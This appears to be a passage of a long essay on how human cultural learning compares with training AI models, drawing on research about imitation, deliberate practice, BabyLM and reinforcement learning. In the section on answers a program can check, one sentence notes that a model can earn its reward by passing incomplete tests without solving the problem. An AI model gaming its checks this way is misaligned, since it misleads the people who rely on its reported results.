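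This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the 5-point gain has a standard error of 2.8 points and could be due to chance. Only three sessions tested the version without guesses, and all three were online, while half the sessions with guesses took place in a laboratory. However, Agranov and colleagues compared the two settings and found no difference.

The results were clearer when students saw only their own draws. Those who could also see other people's guesses were correct about 8 percentage points more often than those who couldn't, but about 8 points less often than students who could see everyone's draws. Groups of eight did no better than groups of four. A guess conveys only part of the evidence behind it, and the more it depends on other people's guesses, the less it conveys of the guesser's own evidence.

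### People and AI systems that learn from each other

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to Rogers' model. It simulates 1,000 people in a world with a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. A person who tries to learn alone succeeds about 63 per cent of the time, after accounting for the model's penalty for learning alone. She can instead copy another person, or ask the AI, which carries no penalty. People who behave correctly are more likely to survive, and new people inherit their way of learning from the survivors.

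The AI learns from everyone at once. If 58 per cent of people behaved correctly at the last step, someone who asks the AI has a 58 per cent chance of getting the right answer. The population ends up at about that level with or without the AI. The AI makes knowledge easier to get but doesn't add to it, so fewer people find things out for themselves, until the benefit is gone.

Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. In one, the AI was unavailable whenever people could expect to do better alone. They used it much less, but the average didn't change. What did help was letting people see the AI's answer, find out whether it worked, and learn alone if it didn't. Such a person ends up correct with probability

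1 − (1 − a)(1 − i)

where a is the chance that the AI is right and i is the chance of succeeding alone. With a at 0.58 and i at 0.63, that comes to about 84 per cent. As more people get the right answer, the AI that learns from them also improves. The gain was smaller when the world changed very quickly.

People might also lose the ability to learn alone if they rarely practise it. In another simulation, each use of the AI multiplied a person's chance of succeeding alone by 0.9, so ten uses reduced it from 63 to about 22 per cent. The population did worse than it did without this effect, even though everyone checked the AI's answers. When people could also learn from one another, which took more effort than using the AI, they gradually used the AI less and did well again. The 0.9 is an assumption, not a measurement of how chatbots affect people's skills.

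Collins and colleagues warn against using their simulations to guide policy, and some of the simplifications matter a lot. The simulations have only one AI and one right answer, and people who check an answer can tell without extra effort whether it worked. That last simplification is reasonable for code that either runs or crashes, but much less so for advice about a career or a slow-acting poison.

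The AI also reproduces the population's average, whereas a real system might do better by combining what people know. If 58 per cent of 1,000 people were right, a system that gave the majority's answer would also be right. But after a change, it would keep giving the old answer until most people had discovered the new one, so it would still depend on people to discover it.

The simulations also describe where a population settles after up to 200,000 steps. Before then, people can benefit from the ease of copying, as they do in the first rows of the table for Rogers' model. The paradox is therefore consistent with chatbots helping people now, but it suggests that the help may shrink if people respond by doing less research, fewer experiments and less checking of their own.

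Finally, Collins and colleagues let the AI learn directly from the world as well as from people. When it could do this with little effort and usually succeeded, the population did much better, even if nobody checked its answers. When it often got things wrong, it spread its mistakes to everyone who trusted it, and checking became more important. These results give some support to Silver and Sutton's proposal, because an AI that learns from experience could supply the new information that copiers lack. But Collins and colleagues chose the AI's success rate, so their simulation can't show how often a real system would succeed.

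## How experts go beyond what they were taught

Most people who add to human knowledge first spend years learning what others already know, unlike the solitary learners in Rogers' model, who find the right answer without help. A violinist, for example, practises scales for a teacher long before she finds a new way to play a concerto. Patel could attribute that discovery to the violinist's lessons, while Sutton could attribute it to everything she tried between lessons.

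### What a music student does between lessons

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) argues that experts owe most of their skill to *deliberate practice*, meaning activities designed to improve performance. The learner works on a task slightly beyond her current ability, gets immediate feedback, and tries again. Usually a teacher chooses the task, diagnoses mistakes and decides when the learner is ready for a harder one.

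Ordinary work is a poor substitute for practice aimed at a particular weakness. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, of which only one or two test his weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, he can face several hundred. Ericsson later argued that doing routine work well may bring no further improvement. People can also stop improving long before they reach their limit. In one early study, typesetters with about ten years' experience improved their performance by 58 to 97 per cent over 20 weeks once they could earn a bonus for improving.

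Ericsson and colleagues studied three groups of ten violin students in Berlin. Professors had picked out the first group as possible international soloists and the second as good violinists, while the third group was training to teach music. By the age of 18, the best students had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. The students estimated these figures from memory. When they kept diaries for a week, they practised about five hours less than they had estimated for a typical week, though all three groups overestimated by similar amounts.

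The study can't show how much of the difference practice caused, because a child who improves quickly may want to practise more. The students were also still learning from other people when they practised alone, since teachers had designed many of the exercises.

Chess players combine imitation and feedback even more closely. Masters told the researchers that they spent around four hours a day studying published games. A player chooses the next move, then checks which move the master in the game made. This is close to how a language model learns from text, but a player who guesses wrong also analyses the position to find out why.

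### How much practice explains

In *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined earlier studies and estimated that practice accounts for 26 per cent of the variation in people's performance in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in professions. Overall, it accounts for about 12 per cent, according to Princeton University's *Becoming an expert takes more than practice* (2014).

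These percentages are squared correlations, so 26 per cent means a correlation of about 0.51. A chess player who has practised more than 84 per cent of other players should, on average, play better than about 70 per cent of them. In professions, the same lead in practice would put someone ahead of at most 54 per cent of her colleagues.

Macnamara (2016) acknowledges in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* that some of the unexplained variation is probably measurement error. Ericsson (2016) had a stronger objection to a later analysis of sports by Macnamara's team, which he said had used the same procedure. The analysis left out two correlations, 0.87 and 0.92, between coach-led individual training and athletes' level, and 9 of the 52 results it included were not pure measures of practice.

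Ericsson was right that practice with a coach may matter more than total hours. But his two correlations come from comparing athletes at separate levels, which can make a relationship look stronger than it is among athletes in general. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, question whether his theory is testable. The theory would be untestable if its defenders could dismiss every weak result by saying that people had practised the wrong way.

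The two sides disagree about why some people perform better than others, which is a separate question from how people become good at all. If every violinist in a study had practised for exactly 7,000 hours, practice would explain none of the variation in their skill, even though none of them could have played a concerto without it.

A more recent dispute is about what young people should practise. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and chess players. They report that the athletes who compete at international level as juniors and those who do so as adults are nearly 90 per cent different people.

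That figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Of every 100 athletes who compete internationally as juniors, about 18 do so again as adults. Those 18 make up 28 per cent of the adult group, which therefore has about 64 members. Together the two groups contain about 146 different people, of whom 12 per cent competed at both levels. Early success is still a good sign, because junior internationals were 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach senior international championships.

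The best adult athletes had practised their own sport less than athletes just below them, and had typically spent nine years of their youth doing two other sports. Nobel laureates had worked in a wider range of fields than winners of national science prizes. In chess, the world's top three had been weaker at 14 than the players ranked fourth to tenth, but this comparison involved only 24 people.

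Güllich and colleagues suggest that trying several disciplines helps people find one that suits them, teaches them to learn in different ways, and protects them from injury and burnout. The first explanation resembles Gopnik's theory of childhood. But an unusually gifted athlete may play three sports and still reach the top in one, while a less gifted rival has to specialise to come close. Practice in the other sports was also organised, so the results give little support to learning without teachers.

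### A nurse and a stock trader

Practice can't help much if there is nothing reliable to learn. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They agreed that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which some cues reliably predict what will happen, and enough opportunity to learn those cues, which depends on good feedback.

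Some nurses who care for sick newborns can recognise a life-threatening infection before a blood test detects it. When researchers asked them how, the nurses couldn't say at first, so the researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the signs they had noticed. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then created a course to teach these signs to new nurses, who could learn from other people what the experienced nurses had to learn from their patients.

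A stock trader gets feedback even faster, because prices change all day. But if public information showed that a share was about to rise, other traders would already have bought it and pushed up the price. So she has few reliable cues to learn from, however many trades she makes, and years of experience may make her more confident without making her more skilled.

Feedback can also confirm a mistake. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues. Like a critical social learner, he tested his belief against results, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

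### Going over the bar backwards

High jumpers work under regular conditions and get a clear result, since the bar either stays up or falls. In the early 1960s most leading jumpers used the straddle, rolling over the bar face down. Dick Fosbury, a schoolboy in Oregon, couldn't master it and went back to the scissors, an older technique in which the jumper crosses the bar almost sitting up.

At a competition in 1963, the high jumper Dick Fosbury began leaning back and lifting his hips to avoid knocking the bar off. By the usual account, he added about 15 centimetres to his best height that afternoon. Over the next few years he developed this into a head-first jump with his back to the bar. His coaches encouraged him to keep working on the conventional technique until his results changed their minds. In 1968 he won the Olympic title with a jump of 2.24 metres.

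The technique works partly because an arched jumper's centre of mass can be lower than the middle of his back. For an evenly weighted body of length L, bent into an arc that spans an angle of 2θ, the difference is:

d = (L / 2θ) × (1 − sin θ / θ)

For a body 1.9 metres long bent into a quarter circle, d is about 12 centimetres. With the same leap, the jumper could clear a bar 12 centimetres higher than if he went over it flat. The advantage over the straddle was smaller, because straddle jumpers also bent their bodies around the bar. Without needing this calculation, Fosbury changed a technique he had learned from others and kept the changes that worked, much as the students did with Derex's wheel.

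The old techniques had also made more sense when they were developed, because jumpers landed in sand or sawdust, where coming down on the back of the neck could cause a serious injury. Foam landing areas were making such landings much safer, but coaches were still teaching the old techniques. Debbie Brill, a Canadian teenager, independently developed a similar jump in the same decade, which suggests that the safer landings mattered as well as Fosbury's inventiveness. Most of the world's best jumpers adopted the new technique within about ten years, and they could learn it by copying.

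### Learning from a better player

In Go and chess, people have learned from machines that surpassed them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a program stronger than any human to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. Human play improved significantly after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

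Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs led players to break with tradition and explore. But a move counts as new the first time a professional plays it, even if she memorised it from a program. The study therefore can't separate copying from exploration, and both probably contributed. Players can memorise a program's opening moves, but a game of Go soon reaches positions they have never studied, where they have to apply what they have learned for themselves.

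The chess study is a clearer case of teaching. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. They showed four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. Four players are a small sample, and practice with difficult positions might have helped them anyway. If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them from a machine that had already done the exploring.

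These players were already among the best in the world, yet they still learned from a stronger player once there was one, so learning from others isn't only for beginners. Their experience probably helped, since a beginner would be unlikely to see what was unusual about a position that surprised a grandmaster.

### A longer apprenticeship

As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Ericsson and colleagues mention that two of the greatest violinists of Tchaikovsky's day refused to perform his violin concerto because they considered it unplayable. Elite violinists now consider it standard repertoire.

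The economist Benjamin Jones calls this problem the *burden of knowledge*. In a 2010 study of Nobel laureates and great inventors, he estimated that they began producing major ideas at about 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at about 31 by its end. They didn't make up for the later start by being more productive later in life. An innovator whose productive years ended at 60 would lose more than a fifth of them by starting eight years later. In a 2009 study of patents, Jones also found that inventors were getting their first patent at an older age, specialising more and working in larger teams.

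Knowledge may not be the only cause of the delay. Universities could have lengthened their training for other reasons, and young scientists may have to wait longer for money and their own laboratory. Still, if people could make major discoveries without learning what was already known in their field, some should be able to get ahead by skipping the training. They seldom do, which supports Patel's view, although employers who require a doctorate would also discourage them from trying.

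Digital copying, which Sutton emphasised, would spare machines most of this burden, but it wouldn't tell us whether they need inherited knowledge.

### Experts without teachers

Experts get feedback at every stage of their development, not only after a period of imitation. Ericsson and colleagues describe a typical path that begins with a child playing at the piano or in a swimming pool for fun. Lessons and regular practice come next, followed by full-time training. A few people then go beyond what their teachers know, but only after that training. The teacher's knowledge matters most in the middle of this path.

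Some people famous for teaching themselves had more help than their reputation suggests. The chess champion Bobby Fischer learned the rules at six and began studying a book of games the same year. The president of the Brooklyn Chess Club started tutoring him when he was seven, and at about twelve he got access to a chess master's outstanding library. Judit Polgár, who like Fischer became a grandmaster at 15, had her father as a coach from age four or five.

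The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan may be the best candidate for an expert without teachers, but even he started with other people's theorems. He had little advanced training. As a teenager he worked through a book that listed thousands of theorems, mostly with little or no proof, so he often had to find his own way of reaching the results. He went on to discover results that astonished leading mathematicians, but he also spent years rediscovering what others had already proved, and some of his early claims about prime numbers were wrong.

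Few people, if any, have reached the frontier of an established field without first learning from others. AlphaZero did so in chess, but with far more practice than any person could get.

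## How learning from people differs from training on text

Ramanujan learned a lot of mathematics from one book, but he could already talk and count when he opened it, and he had learned to do so from other people and from experience. A language model has to learn from text without that earlier learning.

Some human learning resembles pretraining. Six-month-olds can distinguish speech sounds from many languages. Over the following months, they get better at hearing the differences that matter in the language around them and worse at hearing the others. Dupoux and colleagues attribute this to learning from observation, because a baby can register which sounds are common without producing any. Sutton could accept the example, since he counts prediction as a basic kind of learning, but the sounds come from people. Patel's comparison therefore has some merit, though how much it proves depends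 on how human learning and pretraining differ.

### A trillion words

The most obvious difference is that children learn from far fewer words than language models do. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) estimates that a child receives 10 to 100 million words during early development, while a modern language model trains on one to ten trillion. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children hear two to seven million words a year. Even at seven million words a year, a child would need more than 140,000 years to hear one trillion.

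In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers compete to train the best language model on an amount of text closer to the amount of language a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the 2026 limits at 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. The main grammar test uses sentence pairs such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

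*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the best models from the challenge and related studies. The top score on this test was 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, while individual adults score about 90. Children have heard roughly 50 million words by the age of five, when their grammar is much like an adult's, so the models' scores look close to human for a similar amount of language. But on rarer constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples, a model trained on 10 million words scored only 65 per cent, where guessing would get 50. Models hardly did better than chance on forming questions.

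The word limits also make the models seem to need less data than they do. A model may train on its text ten times, so a limit of 100 million words allows a billion words of training. Much of the text is unlike anything a toddler hears, and speech to children made up only about a tenth of the training data for the winner of the second challenge. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the model that led this year's multilingual track at the time it was submitted. Edman and Fraser improved it partly by having a large language model summarise and translate the training text. A small model trained on such text benefits indirectly from all the text used to train the large one.

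Small models also learn grammar best. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track on 8 September, which scored between 36 and 41 per cent on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would get 37.5. Feng and colleagues found the same imbalance when they trained models on transcripts from cameras that recorded what children in 20 families saw and heard. The best model trained on all the families' speech combined scored 67 per cent on a grammar test but about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, on basic facts about the world.

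A transcript leaves out what the child was looking at, and *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) notes that such recordings capture only part of what she heard. A three-year-old can learn that a cup falls by letting go of it, so she doesn't have to work this out from sentences alone. She also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and some of a model's trillions of words may make up for its lack of one. The gap in word counts is therefore a matter of degree and by itself does little to weaken Patel's analogy, though it does show that children and models learn different amounts from each word.

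### Hearing "ibex" at the zoo

The difference grows as a child gets older. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed checklists on which parents of 1,841 American, Norwegian and Japanese children had marked the words their children could say. He modelled the odds that a child says a given word as rising with her age t:

odds ∝ t^κ

If each word a child heard helped her equally at every age, κ would be 1, and the odds would rise by a third between 18 and 24 months. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and with κ at 11, the odds rise about 24-fold in those six months. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before she says it, but a few years later she may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and use it the next day.

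Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' κ stayed around 1. They kept learning, but what they had learned didn't help them learn the next word faster. Children may speed up because their brains mature, or because they use the words they know to work out new ones. The analysis doesn't show which explanation is right, and because it relies on what children say, some of the measured speedup may come from better pronunciation.

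The models used GPT-2, a 2019 design, whereas a large modern model can use a new word correctly after reading its definition once. However, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, cite evidence that the mechanism behind this learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The model also does not retain the word after the conversation ends. A child needs far less language to develop her ability to learn, and she retains what she learns with it. These differences in how the learner changes weaken the analogy more than the difference in word count does.

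### Whom to copy, and what they wanted

A preschooler who hears two people disagree can believe the one who has been right before, whereas a model in pretraining is trained to predict what both people say. The model can learn that one speaker is unreliable, because this helps it predict that speaker's mistakes, but pretraining doesn't reward it for agreeing with the reliable one.

Models can still come to favour reliable sources. In a 2024 paper, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and his colleagues fine-tuned language models on text in which one meaningless tag marked useful statements and another marked useless ones. In later training, the models learned more from new statements with the first tag. They resembled the four-year-olds who preferred an accurate speaker, although the researchers had set up the tags to make reliability easy to detect.

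Children also choose when to learn and from what, whereas engineers usually decide what a model reads and in what order. According to Bazin and colleagues, ordering text from easy to hard has not reliably helped models in the BabyLM challenge, but using a model's own predictions to guide the order has made a substantial difference. So children and models differ only by degree in how much they guide their own learning, at least during training. Once deployed, a model learns "essentially nothing", as Dupoux and colleagues write. It may be able to search for an expert's advice when it gets stuck, but it normally has to search again next time.

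Text can reveal a person's goal better than a silent demonstration can. Someone reading a recipe for making bitter nuts edible learns what the soaking is for, while a girl watching her aunt put nuts in a stream might think she was washing them. When a writer doesn't state her aim, a model that infers it will predict her next sentence better. But the girl can follow her aunt's gaze to see which nut she means. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may also be sensitive to whether the speaker is someone who looks after them, a cue that a model trained on transcripts might miss.

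Knowing what somebody wants is different from wanting it. The girl wants a nut herself, while a model in pretraining only has to predict what her aunt will say next. Their aims differ in kind, but only until a developer gives the model a goal.

### What the page leaves out

Copying text is easier than copying a movement, because the text contains every word the writer chose and a model can produce exactly the same ones. Sutton's objection that nobody can tell a learner which muscles to move therefore doesn't apply to writing.

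Text leaves out much of the work that went into it. A published proof seldom includes the approaches that failed, or the hunch that led to the one that worked. A model trained on the proof is in roughly the position of a baby who hears her mother say "ba". Each has the result and must find its own way to produce something similar.

Some knowledge isn't written down. The nurses who recognised infections in newborns were using signs that had not yet reached the medical literature. Nobody can write down exactly how hard to hit a nut, and few people bother to write that a wet stone is slippery. A large collection of text fills many such gaps indirectly, and video can fill more. But video won't show how heavy the stone feels, so a robot would need its own practice to crack nuts. These gaps weaken the analogy between cultural learning and training on text a good deal for crafts, but much less for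 mathematics, where people can write down almost everything except how they came up with their ideas.

### One wrong turn

A learner also needs to know how to recover from a mistake, which a skilled demonstrator may never show. Suppose the girl has followed her aunt to the stream many times and now walks there alone, copying each step from memory. At each step she has a small chance ε of leaving the path. Her aunt never left it, so once the girl does, she has nothing to copy and her remaining steps are wasted.

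The chance that she first goes wrong at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and she then loses T − t + 1 of her T steps. Adding up the possibilities gives her average loss:

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1) ≈ εT²/2, when εT is small

Now suppose her aunt walks behind her and calls her back after each wrong step. She loses one step per mistake, or εT on average. With ε at one in a thousand:

| Length of path | Average steps lost alone | Average steps lost with correction |
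|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 steps | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 steps | 70.5 | 0.4 |

When the path doubles in length, her loss doubles if her aunt corrects her, but nearly quadruples if she is alone.

The general result, from research on robots, is that a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher encounters can lose as much as εT² over T steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this bound with an argument like the one above. It also shows that no method that relies on fixed demonstrations can avoid quadratic growth in some specially constructed tasks.

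Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, propose a remedy. They let the learner act, ask the expert what she would have done in each situation the learner reached, add her answers to the training data, and train again. If the learner now errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra loss is at most

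uεT

where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a forest path, u is small. On thin sea ice it may be the rest of the trip, and correction after the mistake then comes too late.

Pretraining has the same weakness. The model trains by continuing human text, but when it writes an answer, it continues its own. After an early error, it may be continuing a passage that no careful person would have written. However, the εT² bound describes the worst case. Human writing includes many corrections, so a model can learn to detect an error and correct it.

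After pretraining, developers also train models on the models' own answers, using human ratings or automatic checks. The lack of correction therefore weakens the analogy with a child much less for a finished system than for a model that has only been pretrained. Even then, the feedback is often just a score, so the model has to work out which of several thousand steps was wrong.

Better correction doesn't necessarily produce a better model. In 2025 the BabyLM organisers added a track in which a larger model could give feedback on a small one's writing. In their own trial, the larger model rewrote the small one's continuations of a passage, and the small one learned to prefer the rewrites. The winning team had a larger model score stories for coherence, readability and creativity. That entry averaged 37.6 across the tests, compared with 43.5 for the best model trained only on text under the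 same limit of 100 million words. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining. The two models had different designs, though, so the gap doesn't measure the value of feedback alone.

### Passing knowledge on and finding it out

Alison Gopnik, who sees childhood as a time for exploring, thinks such comparisons miss a more basic difference. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy argued that language models pass on what people have already said, whereas children also try to find out what is true. A model in pretraining revises its predictions when the text differs from them, while a child revises her idea of how a toy works when the toy itself does something unexpected.

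Yiu and her colleagues illustrated this with a test of tool choice. In one problem, the participant must draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is more closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base that can be traced. Children aged three to seven and adults usually chose the useful object. Most of the language models did much worse, although they were good at identifying which objects belong together. GPT-4, the best of them, came fairly close to the children.

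The models in that test are now more than three years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. In a later study, from 2025, Yiu, Gopnik and others showed children and models how an object changed and asked them to apply the same change to another object. The models could often identify what had changed, but they were worse than young children at working out the rule and applying it. Developers have since replaced those models too.

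A better score by the models wouldn't refute Gopnik's argument. Many people have written about the shape of teapots, so a model might choose correctly by combining things it had read. That would be a useful kind of innovation, and much human invention works the same way. But it wouldn't be evidence that the model could discover a property of teapots that nobody had described.

Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans developed the idea in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. On this view, asking whether a language model is as clever as a child is a mistake, like asking whether a library is. In the aunt's lesson, the model would be a new way of passing on what she knows, rather than a learner like the child.

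The comparison to a library describes a pretrained model well and explains why such a model can be valuable even if it discovers nothing. It also supports Henrich's view that inherited knowledge accounts for much of human achievement. But a library doesn't attempt a problem, check the answer and change its methods as a result. Whether an AI system does so depends on what developers add after pretraining.

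### Training on answers that a program can check

When developers of current models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, some of the rewards come from people's ratings and others come from checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a calculation gives the right number or a program passes its tests.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described an unusually simple version of this. It took a pretrained model and, without showing it any worked examples, rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 71 per cent of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition at the first attempt, up from 15.6 per cent before the reinforcement learning. No person had demonstrated the reasoning it learned to use in this stage, but its first successes came from what it had learned from text, as one would expect from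 Patel's argument about priors.

Yang Yue and his colleagues questioned how much reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model. They reported in 2025 that when models could make many attempts at each problem, the original pretrained models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. If so, the models mostly learned to find reliably what they could already find occasionally. This would still be a real improvement, but less than the new knowledge that Silver and Sutton want from experience. Longer training on harder problems could add more.

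Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example of what a system can do when it combines existing knowledge with tests of its own ideas. They used an AI research system, Qiushi Engine, to compete in BabyLM. They say it read the literature, designed and ran experiments, and used the findings to train a better model without human direction. Its first model scored 42.02 on the combined tests, while the best entry from another team scored 41.80. The system then investigated what made training text useful, and found that repeating a passage and restating it in other words taught a model to use context differently. It applied its findings in a second model, which scored 42.25.

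This is closer to seeking truth than to transmission, because the system kept or dropped ideas based on the results of its experiments. But the gains are small, and the account comes from the team that built the system. A public ranking also lets competitors adjust their models to the test. The work shows that an AI system can add modest findings in a field where experiments are quick and a program can score them. This would be much harder in a field where results take years, such as cassava processing.

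A check can also correct a model only on what the check measures. If a program's tests are incomplete, a model can earn its reward by passing them without solving the problem. Gopnik's distinction therefore still matters after reinforcement learning, but it now separates questions that have a good check from those that don't. On many questions about history or how to live, a model still has little to go on except what people have written and which answers they approve of.

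### Agents that learned to imitate

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Avishkar Bhoopchand and his colleagues at DeepMind tried, on a small scale, the order Patel attributes to evolution, in which goals come first and imitation later.

Researchers placed an agent in a simulated landscape with coloured spheres and rewarded it for passing through the spheres in the right order. The order and the landscape changed between episodes, so a route that worked in one was useless in the next. An expert who knew the route was sometimes present, but often disappeared partway through. The agent had a memory, and an additional training task taught it to track where the expert was.

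Nobody rewarded the agent for copying, but copying was the quickest way to earn points. It learned to follow the expert and to repeat the route after the expert had gone. After training, it could do this in landscapes it had never seen, from a single demonstration. It could also follow a human player, although its training had included no human data.

This supports part of each side's case. Sutton can say that the agent learned to imitate through reward, much as Heyes thinks children build imitation from more basic kinds of learning. Patel can say that a learner with a goal soon discovered that copying an expert worked better than searching alone. The agent's imitation is also more like the girl's than a language model's is, because the agent copied to reach a goal it already had. However, the expert always knew the route, so the agent had no reason to become selective about whom to follow.

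The result doesn't carry over to every environment. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, trained agents beside an expert in a game like Minecraft, where players gather materials and make tools. To measure how much the agents learned from the expert, they adapted a score from Bhoopchand's team:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

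E is the expert's own performance. The three values of A are the learner's performance when it can see the expert throughout each episode, for only the first part, or not at all. A learner that could do nothing alone but matched the expert in the other two conditions would score 1. Ye and colleagues' agents scored −0.056, or −0.010 with an extra training task meant to encourage social learning, and neither score differs clearly from zero.

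But these agents could gain almost nothing by copying the expert. Alone, they reached an average of 15.44 of the game's 22 goals, while the expert reached 15.84. A learner that matched the expert would have scored only about 0.025, which is less than the uncertainty in the results. The experiment therefore can't show that the agents were unable to learn from an expert. Testing that would require an expert who knew much more than the agents, as the Netsilik knew much more than Amundsen when he arrived.

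The agents did benefit from company in another way. When four of them learned together without an expert, they used one another's crafting tables more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with the 75 per cent expected if they had picked tables at random. They also reached some of the harder goals more often than an agent playing alone. This required no imitation, because an agent could use any table that another had left behind.
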